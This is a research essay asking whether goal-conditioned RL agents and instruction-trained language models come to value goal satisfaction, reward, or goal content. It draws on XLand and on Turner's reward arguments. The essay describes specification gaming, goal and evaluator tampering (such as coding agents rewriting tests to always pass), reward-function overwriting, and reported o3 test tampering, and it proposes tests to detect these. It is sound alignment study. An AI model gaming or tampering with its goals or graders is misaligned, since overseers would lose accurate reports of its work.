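# Whether goal-conditioned agents learn to value satisfying their goals as such

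## Goal-conditioned training and four things an agent could learn to want

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, and a training algorithm scores the results and adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The simplest form uses one task and one scoring rule, while goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single network on many tasks. At the start of each attempt, the network receives a description of its goal, and the algorithm scores it on whether it achieved that goal. A robot arm trained this way can push a box to any point on a table that someone names. Developers use a similar process to train chat assistants and coding agents to follow instructions.

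It is less clear what such a network wants, if anything, than what it does. It might care about each task while the task lasts, about having its goal met whatever the goal is, about its score, or about nothing at all. The agent would behave the same way during training in all four cases, but its behaviour would differ later, for instance when it discovers that it could swap a hard goal for an easy one. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it steers towards that outcome across varied circumstances, including ones it never met in training, and finds other means when the usual means fail. The word implies nothing about feelings.

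### The formulas

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. An ordinary policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, also takes a goal input $g$, which describes the current task and may be a list of numbers, a logical formula or a written instruction. Each goal input has a goal predicate, a test that is true or false of any state of the world. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an OpenAI paper on robot arms, writes this predicate as $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 when the state meets the goal and 0 when it does not. In the paper's box-pushing task, $g$ is a point in space, and $f_g(s) = 1$ when the box lies within a small fixed distance of that point. The predicate ignores everything else, including where the arm ends up.

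The reward is the number that the training algorithm uses to update the network. In the simplest case it just copies the predicate:

$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_g(s) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Recent work such as *GCHR* (2025) uses this form because the designer doesn't have to invent a measure of partial progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues use the same rule shifted down by one, so the agent gets −1 at every step until the goal holds. The two versions rank behaviour the same way when episodes have a fixed length.

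Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, g)\right]$$

which is in substance the objective in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026). The sum adds up reward over one episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later reward count for less. The inner average runs over the ways an episode can go, and the outer average runs over goals drawn from a distribution $p(g)$. That outer average matters for what the network can come to want. A network with a fixed fondness for purple cubes, which it indulged whatever the goal input said, would do well on the purple-cube tasks and badly on the rest. So training pushes against any standing attachment to one goal content that gets in the way of the others.

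The goal normally stays put for the length of an episode. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), as in most of this literature, the algorithm draws a goal at the start of each episode and the policy works towards that goal until the end. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) makes the assumption explicit by treating the goal as a part of the state:

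$$\Pr(\text{next state } s',\ \text{next goal } g') = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } g' = g \\ 0 & \text{if } g' \neq g \end{cases}$$

Here $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$, and $g$ is the goal before the action. Any outcome with a different goal has probability 0, so no action can change the goal. Engineers use this assumption as a bookkeeping convenience, but it is also the one that matters most for what the agent wants. Because attempts to alter the goal never happen in training, training neither encourages nor discourages them.

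The trainer, on the other hand, changes goals all the time. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate their method with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. Their algorithm takes the record of a failed episode, replaces the goal with one the episode did reach, recomputes the reward, and trains the network on the altered record. They tested it on a toy problem in which the agent must flip a row of bits to match a target pattern. A standard algorithm solved the problem for at most 13 bits, and the same algorithm with relabelled goals solved it for 50.

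Changing the goal to match the outcome is what one would fear from an agent that cared only about having its goals met. But in hindsight relabeling, the training algorithm makes this change, not the network. The network learns which actions reach a given goal, and in the next episode it again faces a goal that it cannot change.

### XLand

The clearest large example of the setup is XLand, a simulated three-dimensional playground from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents there on a very wide range of small games. Each world has floors at different heights, ramps, walls, up to three players, and loose objects in three colours. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes of simulated time.

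XLand goals are logical formulas. The building blocks are four relations (being near, on, seeing, holding) between players, objects and coloured floors, which give 212 basic statements such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". A goal joins these with "and" into options, and joins the options with "or". One example from the paper reads, in words: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is the truth value of the $j$-th statement in the $i$-th option, the reward is

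$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

which equals 1 when every statement in at least one option is true. The agent collects this reward at every step at which the goal holds, so it does best by getting there early and staying there. With about 200 basic statements and three options of three statements each, Stooke and colleagues count more than $10^{18}$ different goals. No network could meet more than a sliver of them in training. Whatever an XLand agent learns to want, it has to build the want from the formula on the spot.

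At each step the network receives a small colour image from the player's point of view, readings of its own acceleration and of any object in its grip, its own previous action, and the goal, encoded as two small matrices. It does not receive the reward. Stooke and colleagues state this several times, and the list of observations in their appendix confirms it. During training, a separate part of the system that estimates future reward for the learning algorithm does receive the last reward, but that part does not choose actions. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes the remark that a goal-conditioned agent, unlike an ordinary one, knows its reward function because it has the goal. In XLand this is true only in the limited sense that the network has the formula and must judge from the image whether it holds.

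The agent seems to track whether it is earning reward. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether a state earned reward, with a balanced accuracy of at least 80 per cent. But in XLand a state earns reward exactly when it meets the goal, so this result cannot show which of the two the network represents. Representing either one would also not show that the agent wants it or feels satisfied by it.

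The architecture also limits the agent's ability to remember a goal. The part of the network that carries memory from step to step never receives the goal, which enters at a later stage that has no memory. Stooke and colleagues swapped the goal partway through an episode on 500 simple tasks, a change the agent had never encountered in training. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the new goal as an agent whose memory they had wiped at the moment of the swap. They suggest that the architecture explains this. An XLand agent can store its previous goal only in the arrangement of the objects around it, so it could hardly keep pursuing that goal after a swap.

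XLand departs from the standard setup in one respect, which is how it rewarded early generations of agents. The final agent came from the fifth of five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. In the first two generations, agents earned as much reward for undoing a goal as for achieving it, which was meant to get timid agents to interact with the world. From the third generation on, they earned reward only for meeting the goal. Conclusions about the final agent's motives should allow for how its ancestors were trained.

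### Language models trained on instructions

Training a language model on graded instructions fits the same formula. The state $s$ is the text so far, including any files or tool results the model has read. The action $a$ is the next piece of text or the next command. The goal input $g$ is the instruction, the distribution $p(g)$ is the mixture of prompts in the training set, and the reward comes from a grader, which may be a program that runs tests, another model with a marking scheme, or a person. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) already lists automating digital user interfaces among the uses of goal-conditioned learning, alongside navigation and robot manipulation. The intended result of training a language model this way is, in effect, a goal-conditioned policy. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the aim, roughly, as AI systems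 that follow our instructions in safe ways.

The fit is looser in three ways that matter later. In XLand, the formula in the goal input also computes the reward. An English instruction has no such formula, so the grader's verdict approximates the instruction's meaning, with varying success. A language model has also read a great deal of human writing before this training begins, including writing about tests, graders and reward, so it can form beliefs about who is grading its work and how. An XLand agent has no source for such ideas. Finally, a coding agent on a real computer may have permission to edit the files that contain its instructions or tests, in which case its actions can change the goal.

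### The four candidates

Suppose that in an XLand episode the goal input specifies that the purple cube should be on the grey floor, and the trained agent carries it there.

One possibility is that the agent wants what each goal describes for its own sake. During one two-minute episode, it wants the purple cube to be on the grey floor. In the next episode, the goal input gives it a different want. The only connection between these wants is the mechanism that turns goal formulas into wants.

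Another possibility is that the agent values satisfying its goals as such. It has a single desire that lasts through all episodes, to satisfy whatever goal input it is given, and it cares about the cube only as a means to that in the current episode. Philosophers call wanting a particular thing a desire *de re*, and wanting whatever fits a description a desire *de dicto*. Lillehammer, in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, applies this distinction to morality. A person may want to do particular right acts because of the features that make them right, or may want to do whatever is right and want the particular acts only as a way of doing so.

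The agent might instead want reward, or a high score from whatever grades it, and move the cube as a means to that. This would be an odd thing for an XLand agent to want, since it never observes a reward, though it could in principle want something it only infers. A language model that knows what a grader is could acquire this desire much more easily. Whether reinforcement produces such a desire at all is disputed.

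The last candidate is that the agent wants nothing and runs on conditional habits. If the formula mentions a purple cube and one is in view, the agent walks to it; if it is holding the cube and the grey floor is in view, it walks there and lets go. Enough habits like these would cover the training tasks. There is no sharp line between a large set of flexible habits and a want, as an example from XLand illustrates. Stooke and colleagues put an agent in a world where its target stood on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. The researchers leave open whether the agent was looking for a hidden ramp or had merely learned to move things around when stuck.

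Training cannot tell the candidates apart, and for the three that involve a want this follows from a line of algebra. Write $g_0$ for the goal at the start of the episode, $g_t$ for the goal in force at step $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Then the agent that cares for goal content, the agent that values satisfaction and the agent that wants reward are trying to maximise, respectively,

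$$\sum_t \gamma^t f_{g_0}(s_t), \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t f_{g_t}(s_t), \qquad \sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

In training the goal cannot change, so $g_t = g_0$, and the scorer is accurate, so $r_t = f_{g_0}(s_t)$. The three sums are therefore equal in every possible training episode, and the same behaviour maximises all of them. A network of habits trained to the same standard would also produce that behaviour. The algorithm updates the network using only actions and rewards, so it has no basis for favouring one candidate over another.

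This argument shows only that reward does not favour one candidate over the others. A network might still find one easier to learn. The argument also assumes an accurate scorer, which is a safe assumption in XLand but often false for language models. When a grader has exploitable flaws, an agent that wants a high score can earn more reward than one that wants the task done, and training will favour it to that extent. A real network could also be a mixture that cares about some goal contents, chases its score on heavily tested work, and acts from habit elsewhere.

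### Gaming the goal, changing the goal, changing the judge

The cases below depend on distinguishing three kinds of misbehaviour that are easily confused. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of an unaltered goal or test in a way that its author did not intend. Goal tampering means replacing or rewriting the goal so that it is easier to meet. Evaluator tampering means changing the mechanism that judges whether the agent met the goal, while leaving the goal itself unchanged.

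XLand has at least one plausible case of specification gaming. In a test task called "Stop Rolling", a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall, which is much closer to what the task's name suggests. Lifting and dropping the sphere satisfied the formula exactly, and all four candidates are consistent with it, so gaming of this sort is little evidence of what an agent wants. Neither form of tampering is possible in XLand, because the agent can only move, look around, grab things and use a gadget, and none of these actions affects the goal matrices or the program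 that computes the reward.

A coding agent has more ways to pass without doing what was asked. Suppose a developer asks it for a function that sorts lists and checks the function with a test script. Writing a function that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers is specification gaming. Editing the task file so that it asks only for lists of one element is goal tampering, and rewriting the script so that it always reports a pass is evaluator tampering. The label is less clear if the instruction was simply "make the tests pass". Rewriting the tests then follows the instruction literally but also corrupts the evaluator, so the label depends on whether the developer meant the tests as the goal or as a check on it.

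### What each candidate predicts

Four situations that ordinary training leaves out would separate the candidates, at least on paper.

| What the agent has learned | It may pick its goal | It may edit its goal | Score and goal conflict | It hears that any output will count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To care for each goal content in turn | No lean towards easy goals, since it wants nothing until a goal is in force | Leaves the goal alone and may guard it | Does the task and accepts a lower score | Still does the task |
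| To value satisfaction as such | Picks the goal it is surest to meet | Makes the goal easier, if it counts whichever goal is in force at the time | Does the task and accepts a lower score | Has no reason to try if the message changes the goal; carries on if it concerns only the scorer |
| To want reward or a high score | Picks the goal it expects to score best on | Makes the goal easier only if the scorer goes by the edited version | Goes for the score | Has no reason to try |
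| Conditional habits, no wants | Picks whatever resembles past successes, with no steady rule | Seldom tries, unless training held something similar | Follows whichever cue is more familiar | Mostly works as usual |

The prediction about editing is the least certain one for an agent that values satisfaction. Such an agent could value satisfying the goal it was originally given, or whichever goal is in force at the moment of satisfaction. If it values satisfying the original goal, it gains nothing by editing and behaves just like an agent that cares about the goal's content. If it values satisfying the current goal, which is the middle sum in the algebra above, it has a reason to edit, because an easier goal is as good as a harder one and quicker to meet. So leaving its goal unedited would not show that an agent cares about cubes.

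Letting an agent choose its goal freely has the opposite weakness. An agent that picks easy goals could want either satisfied goals or a high score. To tell which, one would have to let the agent edit its goal while the scorer kept a copy of the original. The edit would then be useless to an agent that wants a high score but attractive to one that wants whatever goal is in force to be met. XLand agents already make a limited choice when they switch between the options of an "or" goal, but every option satisfies the same goal, and we would expect the switching under all four candidates.

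A conflict between score and goal distinguishes wanting a high score from the two wants that concern the goal, but it can't distinguish those two from each other.

The last case depends on wording, because "any answer is acceptable" changes the goal, while "the checker is broken and will pass anything" changes only the score. An experiment that confused the two, which is easy to do by accident, would fail to separate agents that value satisfaction from agents that want reward. XLand provides no evidence either way because its designers excluded such cases. Stooke and colleagues call a goal trivial if it always holds or never can, and prove that every policy is optimal for such a goal. They left trivial goals out of the evaluation tasks and filtered out training tasks on which an agent acting at random already scored well. Their result is also why the table uses "has no reason to try" instead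 of "stops trying". If everything counts as success, an agent that values satisfaction has no reason to work and, unless effort has some downside for it, no reason to stop, so its behavior may depend on habit.

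## Whether reward becomes what the agent wants, applied to goal satisfaction

Much of the debate over what trained agents want is about reward, and a good deal of it responds to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In that essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training with reward does not generally produce agents that want reward. An agent that wants its goals satisfied, whatever they are, closely resembles one that wants reward, so his argument might apply to both.

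### Turner's argument

Textbooks commonly describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise reward. Turner thinks this confuses the training algorithm with the network it produces. After a rewarded episode, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the actions taken in it. For this to work, the network doesn't need to represent reward, let alone care about it.

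In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing the trash, the bin and the room, so the button press strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but it has no motive to, because thoughts about the button have never guided its actions. If it has come to want the trash put away, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning.

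Turner also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution kept whatever spread genes, but it did not produce people who aim to spread their genes. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

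Turner also notes that some algorithms provably learn the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything. If this held for people, he remarks, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone there. Real agents never try most of what they could do, and training can't strengthen an action that the agent never takes.

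Turner doesn't claim that reward can never become the target. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network's choice of actions directly and don't learn a model of the world to plan with.

### One update, step by step

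A small example illustrates the mechanism. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of three squares, with a purple square on one side and a yellow square on the other. The two colours swap sides in some episodes. The goal input specifies one of the colours. The agent moves once, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if it lands on the specified colour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network chooses by letting four rules vote. Each rule $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and $\phi_i(s,g,a)$ is 1 if the rule favours move $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a move is

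$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,g,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,g,b)\right)}$$

Policy-gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an AI safety organisation's analysis of the motives that training might favour, gives the return from step $t$ as $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. With only one move, the return is just the reward $R$, and the update is

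$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\, R\, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s,g)}{\partial w_i}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Because each rule favours exactly one of the two moves, the derivative is simple. A rule that favoured the chosen move gains $\eta R\,(1 - \pi(a \mid s,g))$, and a rule that favoured the other move loses the same amount.

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and every weight starts at 0. In the first episode, the goal is purple, the purple square is on the left, and the agent happens to go left. In the second episode, the layout is the same but the goal is yellow, and the agent goes right.

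| Rule | Move it favours | Weight at the start | After the purple episode | After the yellow episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and go | Towards the colour that the goal input names | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predict and check | The one whose predicted result passes the goal predicate | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Purple | Towards the purple square | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left | Left | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the purple episode, all four rules favoured the successful move, so all four gained weight, including the two that don't depend on the goal. In the yellow episode, the purple and left rules favoured the wrong move and lost the weight they had gained. (If the agent had gone left, it would have earned 0 and no weight would have changed.) After these two updates, the agent picks the correct square with probability 0.88, whatever the goal and the layout.

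This illustrates Turner's main point. The reward $R$ appears in the network's update only as a multiplier, and none of the rules takes it as an input, so training makes the network better at earning reward without any part of the network representing reward.

The rule closest to wanting satisfaction is "predict and check", and the two episodes strengthened it exactly as much as "read and go". Training will strengthen it more than "read and go" only if three conditions hold. First, the network has to compute the check, because a rule that contributes nothing has a derivative of zero, so training never changes it. Second, the check has to affect the choice of move, because noticing afterwards that the goal was met gets no credit for that move. Third, the rule has to succeed in some episodes where simpler rules fail.

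Varied goals can provide such episodes. Suppose the next goal is "anywhere but purple", with purple on the left. "Read and go" responds to the word "purple" by favouring left, while "predict and check" favours right. If the agent goes right and earns its reward, the weight of "predict and check" rises to 1.5 and that of "read and go" falls to 0.5. XLand goals often contain such negations, so training there rewards a network for evaluating the whole formula instead of reacting to the objects it mentions. Because XLand gives reward for every step at which the goal holds, training also strengthens an agent's recognition that its goal is already met.

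Still, an agent that cares about goal content would also check predicted states against a goal, because doing so helps it find good moves. To distinguish the two kinds of agent, we can separate two versions of the rule, one that checks each predicted state against the goal the agent had at the start and one that checks it against whichever goal will be in force when the state arrives. Since goals never change within an episode, both versions always favour the same move and receive the same update. If a network ends up with only one of them, something other than the updates must be the cause, perhaps that one version is easier to learn or that the network happened to compute it first.

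*Physics of RL* (2026), a forum post, contains a toy model of this kind of competition. It deals with reward-seeking reasoning, but the mathematics would be the same for any motive that applies across many tasks. Let $p$ be the probability that a network reasons in the general way on some task, $u$ its expected reward when it does, and $v$ its expected reward when it relies on skills specific to that task. Then

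$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

If $p$ is a sigmoid function of an adjustable parameter, gradient ascent moves that parameter in proportion to $p(1-p)(u-v)$. The general motive therefore spreads only if it earns more reward than the local skills do, and it spreads slowly if the network rarely uses it at first. Training on more tasks helps the general motive spread if what the network learns about it transfers between tasks better than the local skills do. How much this transfer should favour a want that fits every task depends on what all the training tasks have in common, which is a separate argument.

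The model's assumptions are crude, and the post proposes experiments to check them but reports none. The model still shows why a tie matters. In the first two corridor episodes, wanting satisfaction earned nothing extra, so $u - v$ was zero. One commenter objected that reward-seeking shouldn't develop at all if it relies on local skill in every environment. That objection applies at least as well to wanting satisfaction, because wanting a goal met doesn't tell an agent how to pick up a cube.

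### Which parts of the argument carry over

Turner's robot had no motive to press the button because thoughts about reward had never guided its behaviour. That is plausible for an agent that never observes its reward, but goal satisfaction is usually much easier to observe. The agent has the goal input and some view of the world, and to follow complicated goals well it has to compute something close to the goal predicate before it acts. So even if the agent has no thoughts about reward, it may well have thoughts about satisfaction, and training may have repeatedly strengthened them.

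How easily an agent can see whether it has satisfied its goal depends on the task. An XLand agent can often see whether its cube is on the grey floor. A language model asked for a clear explanation must guess whether the explanation is clear. A coding agent can see whether its code passes the tests, but passing them may not reflect what the developer wanted. In that case the most visible thing that accompanies reward is the score, or something close to it, and training may well teach the agent to value that.

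The point about selection also has a different result when there are many goals. Red objects can always accompany reward when there is only one goal, but no particular object does when there are more than $10^{18}$ possible goals. Meeting the goal, whatever it is, still accompanies reward in every episode. The same reasoning that made reward only one candidate among many therefore leaves satisfaction as one of a few candidates for what the agent wants. It doesn't make satisfaction the leading candidate, because an agent that forms a new want from each goal input also meets every goal.

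Turner's argument that the robot would protect its own values depends on what those values are. An agent that wants the purple cube on the grey floor has a reason not to swap its goal, since it would then stop moving the cube there. But if the agent wants to satisfy whichever goal it has at the time, it lacks this reason, because the swap wouldn't change what it wants. To use the argument to rule out goal tampering, one would first have to show that the agent cares about the particular outcomes its goals specify, which is what is in dispute.

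The rest of Turner's argument applies fully to satisfaction. Training selects for agents that satisfy their goals, but it doesn't follow that they want satisfaction, just as the parallel conclusion about reward doesn't follow. And since training gives no practice at editing goals, an agent that edited its goal would have to work out that this would help, which takes both a suitable want and some ability to plan. The argument therefore undermines the assumption that goal-conditioned agents must value satisfaction, but it gives much less reason to think they don't.

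Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that rewards in multi-task training guide learning and are not a source of value to the agent. His example was DeepMind's work on training agents to play many Atari games. The games keep score on different scales, and the researchers had to keep adjusting the scores so that they remained useful as training signals. They could not simply rescale the scores and add them up as if they measured a single kind of value. Drexler also pointed out that modern systems pool experience from many copies of an agent running in parallel, so a copy doesn't learn specifically from its own rewards.

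The Atari example is weaker evidence about goal satisfaction than about reward. A goal predicate means the same thing in every task, that the goal is either met or not, while the Atari scores had no such common unit. An agent could therefore coherently want its goals to be met. But this shows only that such a want is possible, and Drexler's more basic claim that a training signal need not mean anything to the agent still stands.

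In a later essay, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) notes that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. This matters for the prediction that an agent would seek out easy goals. The trainer decides how many goals an agent gets and which ones, so nothing in training favours an agent that wants more goals. An agent might want to satisfy every goal it has without caring whether it has any. Such an agent could still pick the easier of two goals if it had to choose, but it would have no reason to seek out easy goals.

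### Agents that plan with predicted reward

The most direct reply to Turner is that some agents aim at reward because their designers built them to. An agent can use a model of the world to predict where different actions would lead and how much reward each path would bring, then take the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that is defined to maximise expected reward. He thinks we can learn little from AIXI about the agents that people actually train.

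Practical systems fall somewhere in between. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a study of a DeepMind planning agent, distinguishes several uses of a model. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a model of their environment, uses imagined experience only to train its policy. Once trained, the policy can act without imagining anything, so Turner's argument applies to it much as it does to a model-free agent, except that predicted rewards reinforced the policy. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through possible continuations to find better moves, and its network then learns from the results. The search usually stops well before the end of the game and relies on the network's estimate of how good a position is. The search therefore maximises that estimate, which training has pulled towards the true result but which may be wrong.

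Errors of this kind are common. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that predicting reward is often the bottleneck for model-based agents, especially when rewards are sparse, as when an agent is rewarded only for meeting its goal. The paper's solution was to train the model to predict rewards smoothed over time. An agent that planned with such a model would be aiming at the smoothed reward, which its designers had deliberately made different from the actual one.

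For goal-conditioned agents, this reply gives more support to the view that they value goal satisfaction than to the view that they value reward. Since the reward is a copy of the goal predicate, a model that has learned to predict reward from a state and a goal has learned to predict whether the goal is met. An agent that plans with that model aims at satisfying its goal by design. Whether it would also try to change the goal depends on how it scores its imagined futures. If it scores every imagined state against its current goal, it gains nothing by changing the goal. If its model also predicts the goal input at each later step and scores each state against that, a plan that changes the goal can score well. The model would first have to learn that such changes are possible, which it couldn't learn from training in which goals never change.

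A network without a built-in planner may also learn to plan. *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, a forum post, argues that this is the normal case. It draws on research into meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network with memory trains on many tasks until it can learn a new one within a single episode, without changing its weights. One reader of the post guesses that learned planning could be far better than anything engineers write by hand, while another expects it to be far worse.

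If goal-conditioned agents do learn within an episode, they need feedback during it. An XLand agent doesn't observe reward, so its only sign of success is whether the goal appears to hold. It would therefore learn from satisfaction in the way the training algorithm learns from reward. The agent that made a ramp out of a slab may have been doing something like this. Using satisfaction as feedback would not by itself amount to wanting it, however.

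### Agents that already know what reward is

Turner's argument is weakest for language models. In 2022 he wrote that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model was pretrained on text about graders and reward, so it may produce thoughts such as "the grader will probably check this", which reinforcement learning can strengthen.

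The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more general version of this worry in the comments on the 2022 essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for pursuing reward. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objected that real agents explore only part of what they could do. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would lead an agent to learn task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

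Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion nearly always go together early in training, the agent might come to want the task done, reward, or both. If it mostly wants the task done and is by then smart enough to understand its own training, it might avoid situations that would teach it to want reward instead.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought Byrnes's story was plausible if reward and task completion differ only in rare and drastic cases, such as the agent seizing control of the reward, but less plausible if they differ slightly all the time. A model trained on human ratings can nearly always earn a little more reward by working out which answer the raters will like most. Byrnes replied that other features of training, such as a penalty on complexity, may still favour the motive that earns slightly less.

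In XLand, Christiano's extremely strong condition holds exactly, because the goal formula also computes the reward. Wanting reward therefore gives an agent no advantage over wanting its goal satisfied, and since the reward is hidden from it, the agent seems more likely to want satisfaction. Language models are trained with imperfect graders. If Christiano is right, their training will favour predicting the grader over satisfying the instruction whenever the two require different behaviour, and more strongly the more often this happens. We could therefore infer little about what XLand agents want from evidence that language models seek high scores, and vice versa.

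Redwood Research describes a motive that falls between these. Its analysis mostly concerns agents that want reward for the current episode, or something else close to what training selects for. But it partly covers "messier" agents that pursue a rough notion of scoring well on the task. In a language model, this motive could be hard to tell apart from wanting the instruction satisfied, particularly if the model thinks of the task as whatever the grader checks.

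### Turner's revision and his test

By 2025, language models were regularly finding ways to pass tests without doing the work, and many people took this as proof that Turner had been wrong. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), he argued that they were confused by the term "reward hacking", which covers both specification gaming and reward optimization. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner held that what people had observed was almost entirely specification gaming, which his 2022 essay had not been about. In support of his original claim, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never rewrote its own reward function.

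He did retract one argument from 2022, that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the system wouldn't yet know what reward was. He now says he had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch, and hadn't appreciated that language models already know the concept of reward when they start reinforcement learning. He also considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Language models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may come to act it out. It now seems easy to him to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. And because the concept is there from the start, training can strengthen it.

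He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.
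- The behaviour came from standard training, not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

A second, stricter prediction is about why such a system would behave this way. Refuting it would also require showing that the result does not depend on what the model has read about misbehaving AI, for example by reproducing it in a model that never saw such text.

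Turner admits that a system's motives are hard to establish. A model that mentions getting a higher reward in its written reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, treating reward as a means to something else, or wanting it for its own sake. His test avoids some of this ambiguity by looking at the model's choices instead of its explanations.

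One commenter on the 2025 essay suggested that models such as OpenAI's o3 really "want" to "solve the task", which is closer to valuing satisfaction than to valuing reward. On this account, o3 will sometimes do odd things that nobody rewarded, as long as they fit its sense of what counts as solving the task, which can include tampering with testing code. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, and thought the want was probably confined to certain kinds of coding work. This is weak evidence because it is an impression of how one model behaves, but Turner's two categories leave out the possibility it describes. A model could want to have solved the task, have a loose idea of what that means, and not care about the reward signal at all.

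Another reader asked whether the distinction matters in practice, since specification gaming and reward optimization lead to much the same behaviour unless the system can directly overwrite its reward. Someone else answered that the distinction would change safety priorities. If developers were confident that a model only wanted reward, they could worry less about it acquiring an unforeseen goal and focus on making the reward function hard to exploit.

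### A matching test for satisfaction

In Turner's test, an agent must choose between reward and completing its task. A test for valuing goal satisfaction as such would have to make the agent choose between satisfying whatever goal it currently has and achieving what its original goal described.

Suppose an agent's goal is to have the purple cube on the grey floor, and it can pull one of two levers. The first lever puts the cube on the grey floor but changes the goal input to a goal the agent can never meet. The second leaves the cube where it is and changes the goal input to a goal that is already met. An agent that cares about the cube pulls the first lever, while an agent that wants to satisfy whichever goal it has at the time pulls the second.

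The scorer must also keep scoring against the original goal, and the agent must know this, so that a reward-seeker would pull the first lever. Following Turner's threshold, we could say that an agent values satisfaction if it pulls the second lever more than 70 per cent of the time, across many kinds of goal, after ordinary goal-conditioned training and without any practice at changing goals.

Testing language models would require further precautions. A model normally treats a new instruction as a change of mind by the user, so unless it knows that the user still wants the original task done, pulling the second lever could be ordinary obedience. The model would also have to believe what the experimenters tell it about the scorer. Redwood Research raises the same difficulty for what it calls honest tests, in which developers offer a model real control over its own training process, inside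 an isolated container, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model may suspect that the developers will step in and train against whatever it does.

XLand agents were not trained on text, so they have no stereotype about AI to act out, but nobody can explain the levers or the scorer to them. They would have to learn what the levers do by trying them, and if the experimenters kept updating the network during those trials, the updates would train it to prefer one lever.

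The test would also miss an agent that values satisfying its original goal, because that agent would pull the first lever just like one that cares about the cube. To tell them apart, we could let the agent start work and then show it that it had misread its goal, which had said "yellow cube" all along. An agent that values satisfaction should stop pursuing the purple cube at once, while one that cares about the purple cube might take longer to stop. This could only work on an agent that remembers its earlier goal. An agent that forms its aims anew from the goal input at every step, as XLand agents seem to, would switch immediately whichever it valued.

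## The argument from what all training tasks have in common

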